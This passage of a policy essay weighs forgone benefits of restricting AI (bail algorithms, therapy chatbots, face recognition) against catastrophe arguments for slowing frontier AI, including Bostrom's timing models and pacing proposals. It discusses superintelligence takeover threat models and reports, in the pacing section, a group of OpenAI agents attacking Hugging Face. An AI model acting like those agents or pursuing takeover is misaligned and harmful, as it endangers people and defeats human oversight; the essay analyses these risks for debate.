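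The philosopher Robert Nozick thought rights limit what a person or government may do, even to stop others from committing more violations. On his view, the police may not violate the privacy of a whole crowd to prevent a few assaults, even though the victims of those assaults have rights too. He rejected the idea that a government should prevent as many rights violations as it can, which he called a "utilitarianism of rights." His view relies on something like the distinction between doing and allowing harm, which is harder to apply to a government that owes its citizens protection.

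In practice, courts usually weigh privacy against other aims. The European Convention on Human Rights allows governments to limit privacy where necessary to prevent crime. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in London ruled that police in South Wales had used live face recognition unlawfully, partly because their rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. But the judges accepted that the intrusion had been proportionate to the benefits on the occasions in question. The European Union's AI Act bans live face recognition by police in public places, with exceptions for purposes such as finding missing children and preventing terrorist attacks.

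The case for a ban is much stronger for scanning crowds than for comparing one image from a crime scene with a set of police photos. A crowd scan affects everyone who walks past. When police compare a single image, the main danger is arresting the wrong person, which they can reduce without giving up the software. Detroit settled with Williams in 2024 and agreed that officers would no longer arrest anyone based on a match alone. They must also find other evidence before showing a matched suspect's photo to a witness, which matters because a face similar enough to produce a false match may also mislead the witness.

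### Whether people can get the benefit another way

Critics of a particular AI system often say that something simpler would meet the same need. New York City built a chatbot to answer questions about city rules, and it told one user that a business could legally fire an employee for complaining of sexual harassment. A well-organized page of the rules would have avoided that mistake.

Other critics want a different kind of AI. In *Beyond Impact Lingo*, Deshmukh and Samdub (2026) propose smaller models suited to local languages and specialized models for particular climate problems. Birhane would support small community organizations instead of large companies. She also argues that problems such as hunger and violence against women need political decisions, which no technology can replace.

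She is right that software can't end hunger, but a tool that made a small difference could still be worth having. And an alternative prevents the harms of inaction only if somebody provides it. Deshmukh and Samdub describe many community projects as short of resources and "struggling to survive." If a government bans a commercial translation tool for a language that no community project covers yet, speakers of that language have no translation tool in the meantime.

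The 1978 nitrite rules show how the argument can succeed, because regulators required a safer recipe for bacon instead of just banning the old one. A critic of an AI system can make an equally good case by naming a substitute, showing that it works and explaining who will pay for it.

Developers often build specialized chatbots by further training a general language model, so a rule against large models could also eliminate some of the small ones that critics prefer.

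### Ethicists who count underuse as a harm

Some AI ethicists treat lost benefits as part of their subject. In *AI4People*, an ethical framework for a European forum, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) list underusing AI as a risk alongside overusing and misusing it. They warn that "fear, ignorance, misplaced concerns or excessive reaction" could keep a society from using AI as much as it should, so that it forgoes significant benefits.

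An opportunity cost, which is what you give up by not choosing the best alternative, is close to what critics of precaution mean by a forgone benefit. Floridi and colleagues say that underuse happens for "the wrong reasons," so a hospital that rejects a sepsis model after testing it isn't underusing AI in their sense. But their framework includes no way to measure underuse, and both sides of a dispute will usually think their reasons are the right ones.

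Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are Princeton computer scientists known for criticizing exaggerated claims about AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change society gradually, over decades, as electricity did. They favor policies that build *resilience*, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, over policies that try to keep powerful AI out of most people's hands.

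For example, someone could use a chatbot to write fraudulent emails. The developer can't easily prevent this, because a fraudulent email may look just like an ordinary business message. Email providers and banks know more about where a message came from and where the money is going, so Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on them for much of the defense. People could then keep a useful writing tool.

They also worry that tight control would leave AI in the hands of a few companies, so that one failure could affect everyone. And they warn against labeling a whole field, such as insurance, as high-risk. An insurer might use AI to deny claims or merely to turn scanned forms into text, and those two uses differ from each other more than most industries do.

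Resilience works best when people notice a harm quickly and can repair it, as when a bank refunds a stolen payment. It can't give someone back a month spent in jail. Narayanan and Kapoor accept some restrictions. They wrote *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023) with Angelina Wang and Solon Barocas. The paper argues that software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behavior, such as bail software, is illegitimate by default, and that its developers should have to show otherwise.

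### Bail decisions by judges and algorithms

When police arrest someone in the United States, a judge usually decides whether the person waits for trial at home or in jail. The decision depends on predicting whether the person would miss court or commit another crime if released. A mistake can lead to one of those outcomes or put someone in jail unnecessarily.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) tested whether an algorithm could predict better than judges which defendants would fail to appear in court. It used about 555,000 cases from New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges had released about 74 percent of these defendants, and about 15 percent of those released failed to appear. The algorithm learned from age, current charge and criminal record, but not race.

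The researchers then simulated a policy in which the algorithm ranked defendants by risk and the court detained the riskiest. They report two versions of the result:

- If the court detained as many people as the judges had, failures to appear would fall by up to 24.7 percent.
- If failures to appear stayed at the same rate, the court could detain up to 41.9 percent fewer people.

New York judges were supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return, so the article often uses "crime" to mean failure to appear. In additional tests, arrests for new crimes, including violent crimes, also fell.

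Judges detained about 146,000 defendants in the sample, so a 41.9 percent reduction would mean about 61,000 fewer detained over five years. If the simulation is right, those detentions are harms of inaction, because better predictions would have spared these people time in jail without increasing missed court dates.

Judges' mistakes explain the gap. They released nearly half of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1 percent, and 56 percent of those released failed to appear. The judges were also inconsistent. A model that merely imitated their usual decisions did better than they did, presumably because it treated similar cases alike.

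One objection is that nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done, and the judges may have noticed something in court that wasn't in the records. Kleinberg and colleagues addressed this by comparing judges, because some are much stricter than others and courts assign cases to them more or less at random. They started with the people whom lenient judges had released and let the algorithm choose whom else to detain. The algorithm prevented more failures to appear than stricter judges did when both detained the same number of additional people.

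A more common objection is that risk scores are racially biased. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016) examined COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in Florida. Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants as higher risk. Arrest records can also make a biased prediction look correct, because police arrest more people where they patrol more.

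But judges may be biased too, and a programmer can adjust an algorithm but not a judge. When Kleinberg and colleagues required the algorithm to release the same share of each racial group, failures to appear still fell by about 23 percent. This constraint doesn't remove bias from the underlying records, though missed court dates depend less than arrests do on where police patrol.

The gap between a simulation and a real courtroom is probably the most serious problem. Starting in 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson (2018) found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* that judges released somewhat more people at first, then gradually moved back toward their old habits. Failures to appear and new crimes did not fall. Like the doctors who used GPT-4, the judges gained little from a tool that might have done better alone.

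Courts can also improve attendance without predicting anyone's behavior. Many people miss court because they forget. *Behavioral Nudges Reduce Failure to Appear for Court* (Fishbane, Ouss and Shah, 2020) reports that text message reminders in New York City reduced missed court dates by 21 percent. The study covered people with summonses for minor offenses, so reminders might work less well after a serious arrest. Still, the effect is nearly as large as the algorithm's simulated one, and reminders are cheap and put nobody in jail. A court could also use reminders and the algorithm together.

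The rights objection applies here as well, since it seems wrong to jail people for what they might do. But a judge who detains someone as a flight risk is also making a prediction, usually less accurately than the algorithm, so removing the software doesn't resolve the objection. A critic who wants to abolish the algorithm but keep the judge's discretion needs a different argument, perhaps that people can question a judge's reasons more easily than a risk score. That may be worth something, but a defendant might reasonably prefer a better chance of release.

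### Therapy chatbots

In August 2025, Illinois passed a law that prohibits anyone from offering therapy through AI, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and, if the patient consents, keeping notes, but they may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with patients, even under their supervision.

The best evidence of the benefits such a law could block comes from Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built by training language models on examples of good therapy. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested it on 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks, and the others went on a waiting list.

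Among participants with depression, scores on a 27-point scale fell by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list. Symptoms of anxiety and eating disorders also improved more with the chatbot.

A waiting list is a weak comparison if you want to know whether a chatbot can replace a therapist. Some of the improvement may have come from getting attention or expecting to feel better. But it is a fairly realistic comparison for people who can't get a therapist, since their alternative to a flawed chatbot may be no treatment. More than 120 million Americans live in areas that the federal government classifies as short of mental health workers.

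The trial also excluded people who were actively suicidal, and staff monitored the conversations. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate responses from Therabot. The results therefore support a supervised chatbot for people who aren't in immediate danger, but provide little evidence about an unsupervised one for everybody.

The reported deaths involve different products. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, a companion app. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT. Both families sued. The Raines allege that ChatGPT discouraged their son from telling his family how he felt, and OpenAI denies responsibility for his death.

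These cases are a serious warning, but they can't show how often chatbots cause deaths or prevent them. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. In a group that large and troubled, some people would die whatever the chatbot did, and others may be alive because it urged them to get help. Helpful conversations don't lead to lawsuits, so they are less likely to become public.

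Letting chatbots offer therapy endangers people in crisis, especially teenagers who trust a chatbot that responds badly, but a ban harms people with milder problems who would have improved with a tool like Therabot and have no good substitute. The two groups overlap because someone with mild depression can become suicidal.

Illinois's law may also miss much of its target risk. It restricts products offered as therapy, but people can still discuss their problems with a general chatbot that isn't offered as therapy. If the law keeps tested tools off the market, some of their users will probably turn to untested ones. That would create a countervailing risk for much the same people.

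California took a different approach in a 2025 law on companion chatbots. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to crisis services. They must also remind users they know are minors to take breaks during long conversations. The law covers products more like the ones in the lawsuits and leaves them available, although users may not follow a referral.

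Supervised use could lower both risks if it doesn't take too much of therapists' time. Staff in the Therabot trial intervened 28 times for 106 users, about once for every four people. If a therapist spent half an hour on each intervention, a thousand users would need about 130 hours of work, compared with 4,000 hours to give each of them just four one-hour therapy sessions. Reading every conversation would take far longer than the interventions, so the savings depend on software that reliably picks out the dangerous ones. A missed warning could be fatal, and the trial was much too small to show how often that would happen.

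A state could test supervised chatbots by licensing them for adults, starting with a few clinics and requiring those clinics to report every emergency. It could exclude people at high risk, as the trial did, and compare the patients with others still waiting for a therapist. Illinois's ban on therapeutic conversations with AI prevents clinics from trying this.

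## How those who fear catastrophe answer

Halting work on more powerful AI could delay cures for diseases that kill millions of people a year, and many people who want to slow AI down believe it can produce those cures. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Yet in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable.

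### Stakes that dwarf the delay

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) offers an argument for waiting, though it begins with a calculation that seems to favor hurrying. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has roughly 10^13 stars. If each star could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would forgo more than ten trillion lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10^29 lives per second. On an impersonal view, which counts people who might never exist, speeding up technology by even one second would do more good than almost any charity.

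Bostrom then compares the loss from delaying a flourishing future with the loss from extinction. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would use up 1 percent of that time. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would raise the expected value of the future by at least 1 percent, which makes up for the delay. Because galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom concludes that reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth "a delay of over 10 million years."

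By the same arithmetic, a one-year pause in AI development is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion. But a pause could also raise the risk, for example by letting a careless developer take the lead, and it would be a mistake if it raised the risk by more than one in a billion. Nobody can estimate the effect of a pause to within one in a billion, so the argument shows that safety matters far more than speed, but not that a pause makes people safer.

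The ten-million-year figure also depends on counting a life in the distant future as much as a life today. If future welfare counted for 1 percent less each year, reducing risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of only about one year. Many philosophers reject such discounting because pain hurts just as much when it happens later. Bostrom thinks his conclusion could hold with some discounting, but it couldn't hold at a rate of 1 percent a year.

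The most important assumption is the impersonal view. Bostrom also considers a person-affecting view, which counts only people who exist now or will exist anyway. If nobody alive today will live to see other galaxies settled, extinction would take an average of about 40 years from each living person. He ranks that loss with other great tragedies, such as poverty and disease, and thinks preventing it would be very important but not always the top priority.

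If advanced technology might let people alive today live for an extremely long time, they have even more to lose from extinction, but also more to lose from delay. Someone with a person-affecting view then has to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe. In later work on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom tries to calculate that balance.

People can oppose gambling with eight billion lives without taking an impersonal view, as Häggström does. They need something like that view only to claim that almost any length of delay is worth a small reduction in risk.

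### Barnett's objection

Matthew Barnett, co-founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, argues that the usual case for delay relies on further assumptions its supporters seldom state. One is that the future would have little or no value if AI replaced humanity. An AI that killed everyone might go on to settle the galaxies, which an asteroid that did the same would leave empty.

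Bostrom's 2003 definition of an existential risk covers anything that would destroy "Earth-originating intelligent life" or drastically limit its potential. A superintelligence built on Earth would arguably count as such life. So an advocate who considers its takeover an astronomical waste has to show that its future would contain far less value than a human one.

Advocates can try to show this by arguing that a superintelligence might have no experiences at all, or might pursue a goal that nobody has reason to care about, such as filling planets with identical machines. These worries are reasonable, but they are claims about what future AI will be like, and the size of the universe is not evidence for them. If AI systems could have good lives, someone who cares only about the total amount of welfare might not mind much who has it.

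Most people would still object to an AI takeover that killed them and everyone they knew. But that reason for opposing a takeover depends on the interests of people alive today, who also lose the most from waiting for cures. Barnett's objection therefore makes it harder to condemn a takeover on impersonal grounds while dismissing the deaths from delay as too small to matter.

A defender of delay can hold a mixed view, on which killing everyone alive is a terrible wrong and the loss of humanity's future makes it worse. That seems closer to what most advocates believe. On this view the deaths from delay also matter, so the advocate has to say how large the risk is and how much a delay would reduce it.

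The case for delay also depends on whether the reduction in risk lasts. If researchers spend an extra year on safety and developers then ignore their work, people will have waited longer for AI's benefits without being any safer.

### Benefits that depend on survival

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), put the risk so high that they hardly need to weigh it against the benefits. They argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers cannot choose precisely what the AI systems they train will end up wanting. They think a superintelligence would probably want something that leaves no room for people, and would be able to take the resources people need to live. Researchers usually learn from their failures, but they could not learn from this one because nobody would survive it.

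If those who fear catastrophe are right, a ban on superintelligence forgoes almost nothing, because nobody would survive to benefit from the technology. But this answer depends heavily on their estimate of the risk. If superintelligence would cure a fatal disease unless it killed everyone first, a patient would have a 1 in 20 chance of a cure at a 95 percent risk. At a 5 percent risk, her chance would be 19 in 20, and a ban would take away nearly all of the predicted benefit.

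Even a 95 percent risk of catastrophe wouldn't make the benefit worthless to everyone. Someone who will otherwise die this year might prefer a 1 in 20 chance of surviving to none, if she thought only of herself. But most people aren't in that position, and many of those who are have children whose lives would also be at risk.

Soares has said that experts disagree about whether the chance of disaster is 2 to 20 percent or more than 90 percent. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate for extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5 percent. At 5 percent, an advocate of delay can no longer claim that there are no benefits to forgo, but can still argue that a 5 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths. That is a strong argument for delay if it would remove most of the risk, but a much weaker one if it would remove little.

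Soares also compares AI to a bridge, in remarks quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). He argues that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2 percent or a 90 percent chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it immediately. The comparison works even if the lower estimate is right. But drivers can usually take another route. Closing the only bridge to a hospital would be a harder decision, especially if repairs might take decades.

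Soares adds that AI's potential to wipe people out is "much easier to realize" than its potential to cure aging. He thinks AI systems will have harmful goals by default, and that nobody knows how to give them useful ones. Critics of a pause can argue the reverse. The disagreement is mostly about how hard alignment is, and success with today's chatbots is weak evidence about systems that could outwit their developers.

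This leaves the benefits of systems more capable than today's but too weak to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings a larger prize, but the top rung explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is. On this view, an early halt therefore means giving up some safe rungs. The higher the exploding rung turns out to be, the more benefits the halt gives up.

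### Exemptions for narrow AI

Many advocates say that people can have most of AI's benefits without superintelligence. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, accepts that AI tools may bring "unprecedented health and prosperity." It leaves medical AI alone and calls for a prohibition only on superintelligence, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so.

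The institute's director, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, offers a more detailed plan in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He is most worried about systems that combine autonomy, generality and high intelligence. A program that predicts protein shapes may be extremely good at its task, but it can't run a company or make its own plans. Aguirre would lightly regulate systems with one of these properties, apply stricter rules to systems with two, and require developers to show that systems with all three are safe. He would also cap the computing power that anyone could use to train or run a model.

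MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is much stricter. It would prohibit training runs that use more than 10^24 operations, the basic calculations a computer does, and monitor many smaller ones. An international body could make exceptions for fields such as medical technology and self-driving cars. Aguirre's cap on training is 10^27 operations, a thousand times higher. Leading models already use about that much, according to an opinion piece in a Korean newspaper, OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*

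These exemptions would protect most of the benefits that researchers have measured so far, such as lower crash rates for driverless taxis and less work for radiologists. Narrow systems have also made major contributions to science. Two developers of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for that work.

Narrow AI may not be enough to produce the promised cures. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagines AI doing nearly everything biologists do, including choosing problems and designing experiments. Such a system would be autonomous, general and highly intelligent, the three properties that worry Aguirre. AlphaFold, a narrow model, can help a biologist who already knows which protein to study. But many drugs fail because their designers chose the wrong target in the body, and there is little evidence yet that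 narrow models can fix that.

General models may also be better at some medical tasks than models built for medicine. *AI 173 AI Pauses* relays a claim that GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 outperformed specialized clinical AI. If that pattern holds, a patient who can use only exempt systems will get worse advice. The pattern may not hold for protein design or reading scans, where the data are unlike ordinary text.

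Narrow AI systems can be dangerous too. A commenter on the essay *The costs of caution* worried that a model as good with viral genomes as GPT-4 is with language could threaten civilization. An exemption for biology would need its own safeguards against people who want to design a virus.

### Whether inspectors could police the exemptions

A limit on computing power is relatively easy to check. Inspectors can count chips, which only a few factories make, and a company can work out before training starts whether it will exceed the limit. Lower limits are harder to enforce. About 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips could carry out 10^24 operations in a month. MIRI's draft would therefore require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 of these chips.

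Inspectors can't tell what a model is for from the computing power used to train it. ESM3, a model that designs proteins, took about 1.07 × 10^24 operations to train, just over MIRI's limit. To allow it, they would have to look at the training data. In a 2023 essay for Time, Yudkowsky suggested he might exempt AI trained only on biology problems, as long as it wasn't trained on text from the internet or to the point where it started to talk or plan. He added that he would drop the exemption if it complicated the ban.

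An exemption based on training data seems workable, because inspectors can tell protein sequences from web pages and can test whether the finished model answers ordinary questions. But it would not cover the general models that may help doctors most. A looser exemption, for any model with a medical purpose, would cover those models, but it would also let a company train a powerful general system by claiming it was for medicine.

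The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban only on superintelligence, which keeps the forgone benefits small, but developers might not know that a system was superintelligent until they had built it. Lawmakers would need to set an earlier limit, such as one on computing power or on AI that improves itself, and a larger safety margin would restrict a larger number of useful systems.

### From two weeks to no end date

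Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have, but he doesn't want to halt development. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behavior. He argues that researchers can learn more from today's models, and that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if they used the time well.

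Amodei changed his mind in 2026 for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. A group of OpenAI's agents had also attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which led to OpenAI's first pause. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar goals could take over much of the internet.

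In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would include a speed limit on self-improvement. The limit might make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Anthropic adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*.

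Others want much more. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until comprehensive federal rules are in place. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, called for "an immediate, indefinite, international moratorium" in The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*.

| Proposal | What has to wait | For how long |
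|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own rule | Using a new model to improve the next one | 14 days |
| Anthropic's own delay | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks |
| Amodei's proposed law | Using a powerful new model to develop its successor | 60 to 90 days |
| Amodei's September essay | Reaching critical levels of capability | "an extra year or two" |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Advanced AI development | Until federal rules are in place |
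| Sanders and Casar's bill | Superintelligence | Permanently |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Superintelligence | Until there is scientific consensus and public support |
| Krueger's moratorium | Frontier AI development | Indefinitely |

A short wait can add up if it applies to every generation of models. Suppose developers would otherwise produce a new generation every six months, but each generation had to sit idle for 90 days before developers could use it. They would produce four generations in three years instead of six. This estimate probably overstates the effect of Amodei's law, because developers could keep working with their older models during the wait.

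Supporters of a slowdown often say it only postpones the benefits, but people who die in the meantime would never receive them. The claim is most persuasive for the shorter proposals, which would leave existing models in use and delay better ones by months. Under an indefinite moratorium, many people alive today might never see the benefits. A permanent ban on superintelligence would rule out any cure that only a superintelligence could find.

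The ban that Yudkowsky and Soares propose could be long. One of their suggestions is to use biotechnology to make people more intelligent, so that later researchers have a better chance of solving alignment, and this could take a generation. Their case for such a long ban therefore relies much more on their estimate of the risk than on the idea that people will get the benefits eventually.

### The employees' letter

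On July 28, 2026, before either of Amodei's essays, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier." They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the statement, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it.

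The letter avoids most of the dispute over forgone benefits because it doesn't call for a slowdown yet, and preparing to inspect data centers doesn't delay any cures. Its opening sentence expresses hope for "a dramatically better future," and it says society may need extra time "to realize AI's potential." It doesn't estimate what would be lost in a slowdown or who would bear the loss.

Soares objected that the phrase about AI's potential assumes AI is a good thing that needs a little extra care. Mowshowitz thought this objection too harsh, because vague wording let people who disagreed about the danger sign the same request. One signer, an OpenAI employee who goes by viemccoy, said he was on the side of "eliminating death and disease" and promised to fight any attempt to pause forever.

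One indirect drawback of having tools to slow AI down is that governments may use them too readily or for too long. But without those tools, a government that suddenly faced a dangerous model would have only crude measures, which would probably do more harm to useful AI.

### Replies from industry and government

Some opponents questioned the motives of the people asking for a slowdown. Huang and Isaac report in *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown* that David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, told the companies to "stop pretending" that they were acting purely out of altruism. He said that if they feared superintelligence, they could simply agree not to build it. Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* reports that the investor Michael Burry also called the proposal self-serving, since slower development protects companies already ahead.

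A slowdown could do more good than harm even if its proponents are self-interested, but their self-interest gives lawmakers a reason to check the details. After the second essay, Sacks claimed that Anthropic's lobbyists wanted the rules to cover models trained with 10^25 operations, about a hundredth of what leading models use. He argued that this would burden start-ups that adapt smaller models. If he has described the proposal correctly, the rules could deprive people of the benefits of many systems that pose little risk of catastrophe.

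Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI distrusts Anthropic for nearly the opposite reason. He liked the second essay, but he said the only federal bill the company had supported was an industry draft that would override some state laws and limit the government's power to block dangerous models. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but doesn't think the head of a company winning that race should decide its speed.

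An obvious weakness of Sacks's suggestion that companies just stop is that each company is under pressure not to slow down alone, as the employees' letter describes. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, thinks companies already have strong reasons to make their systems safe. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse agent without demanding that its competitors do the same. Meta has a reason to delay a product whose flaws would embarrass it, but a company has much less reason to prevent a disaster that would mostly harm other people, especially if a competitor might cause it anyway.

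Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, came closest to making the argument from forgone benefits. He supported outside evaluators and "deliberate pacing," but he also wanted to "accelerate and spread the benefits of AI" across countries and companies. These aims are largely compatible, because hospitals and schools can adopt existing models while developers take longer over new ones.

Governments objected mostly on grounds of national power. Trump called the fear that AI could take over the world a "hoax" and refused to risk America's lead over China. China's *Global Times* accused Amodei of trying to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Each country's suspicion of the other makes a joint slowdown harder to arrange, but neither objection is evidence that a joint slowdown would do more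 harm than good. Trump's administration did accept some outside checks in a voluntary September accord with AI companies, which Amodei notes called for steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

People who wanted stronger measures were dissatisfied too. Casar replied to the second essay that governments must ban AI "too powerful for humans to control." Andrew Yoon, of the AI safety group CivAI, thought the proposed waiting periods were too short to stop AI progress from speeding up dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued that regulators can't judge models case by case, because nobody knows how to reliably determine what a model might do later. If they are right, exemptions that require an official to judge a particular medical system safe have the same problem.

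Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause if every country took part. Universal participation would remove the first reason and leave the other two. The benefits would then count against the pause only to the extent that Amodei is right about safety, and Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes companies can build AI safely.

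## Calculating how long a delay is worth

Proposals to slow AI range from a 14-day wait to a permanent ban, and their supporters rarely explain how they chose the length. Bostrom tries to calculate the right length in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He takes a person-affecting view, so he looks for the launch date that gives people alive today the longest and best lives they can expect. This calculation leaves out future generations, who accounted for nearly all the value at stake in his earlier paper "Astronomical Waste."

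### Launching now or never

Bostrom starts by comparing launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Without superintelligence, he assumes the average person has 40 years left, roughly the gap between worldwide life expectancy at birth (about 73 years) and the median age (a little over 30). With it, he assumes medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07 percent, that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate, people would still die in accidents, but they would live another 1,400 years on average.

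If the launch might also kill everyone at once, it raises life expectancy as long as:

(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 percent. If superintelligence would extend the average only to 60 years, the limit is 33 percent. If those 60 years would also be twice as good as life today, the limit is 67 percent.

Readers on LessWrong, an online forum with many members who worry about AI, complained that the 1,400-year figure looked arbitrary, and Bostrom agreed that he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily." The exact number matters little, though, because even a life expectancy of 400 years would put the limit at 90 percent. It matters much more whether superintelligence would stop people from aging at all.

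The 97 percent figure is easy to misread as an acceptable level of risk. At a risk of 96 percent, the average would rise to 56 years, but everyone would have a 96 percent chance of dying immediately. Bostrom told one critic that calling such a risk acceptable would be highly misleading, since this first model shows only that the average goes up.

The average also doesn't show who gets the treatment. Suppose only a tenth of humanity received it and everyone else still had 40 years. Average life expectancy would be 176 years if the launch succeeded, so launching would raise the average at any risk below 77 percent. But nine people in ten would take that risk without any gain in life expectancy.

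### Finding the best date

If researchers make the technology safer every year, people can wait for a lower risk, but some of them will die during the wait. Bostrom's second model finds the point at which waiting stops being worthwhile. It uses four quantities:

- m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, which he sets at 1/40, or 2.5 percent.
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, which he sets at 1/1,400.
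- P is the chance that launching now would kill everyone.
- k is the continuous rate at which safety research lowers P. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, k is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.

Suppose people are deciding whether to wait slightly longer. For each year of waiting, the risk falls at a rate of kP, and avoiding a catastrophe is worth 1/m₁ years of life. People also live through the wait itself, which adds one year per year. Against this, a share m₀ of them die before the launch, and each loses a (1 − P) chance of living another 1/m₁ years. The gains and losses balance when:

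kP/m₁ + 1 = m₀(1 − P)/m₁

Multiplying by m₁ and solving for P gives the rule for launching:

P = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + k)

People should wait while the risk is above this level and launch when it gets there. In Appendix A, Bostrom writes down the total expected years of life for each launch date and finds the date that maximizes it. He states the answer as a waiting time, where P₀ is the risk today:

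t = (1/k) × ln[P₀(m₀ + k) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

This is the same rule, since t is how long the risk takes to fall from P₀ to the launch level.

If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the launch level is 0.0243 ÷ 0.130, or 18.6 percent. The risk reaches that level in about eight months, which matches Bostrom's table. The table below shows some of his other results.

| Yearly fall in risk | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 95% risk today |
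|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 31 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

(One entry differs from his. He printed 14.3 years for a 95 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, but a LessWrong commenter noticed that his formula gives about 31.)

The optimal delay is longest when the risk is high and progress in reducing it is fairly slow. If progress is very fast, a short delay is enough. If it is very slow, most people would die before the risk fell much, so there is less reason to wait unless the risk is extreme.

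The short waits depend heavily on a cure for aging. If a successful launch gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, the launch level in the main example would be 6.4 percent instead of 18.6 percent, and people should wait about 11 years instead of eight months. They would have much less to gain from the launch, and the 40 years they already have would make up more of what they risked.

Waiting a few years past the best date also reduces life expectancy only slightly. In the main example, launching immediately gives people 1,120 more years on average, waiting eight months gives them 1,121, and waiting five years gives them 1,094. The five-year wait is only about 2 percent below the best result, and it cuts the risk of extinction from 20 percent to 12. Someone who cared even slightly about anything besides the lifespans of people alive today could therefore favor a much longer wait. The commenter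 who found the error in the table calculated that people willing to give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for future generations should wait 11 years. They could still expect to live about 1,000 more years.

### Discounting, better lives and caution

Many people care less about a year of life the further in the future it is. Bostrom models this with a discount rate. At a rate of 3 percent, each year of life counts for about 3 percent less than the year before it.

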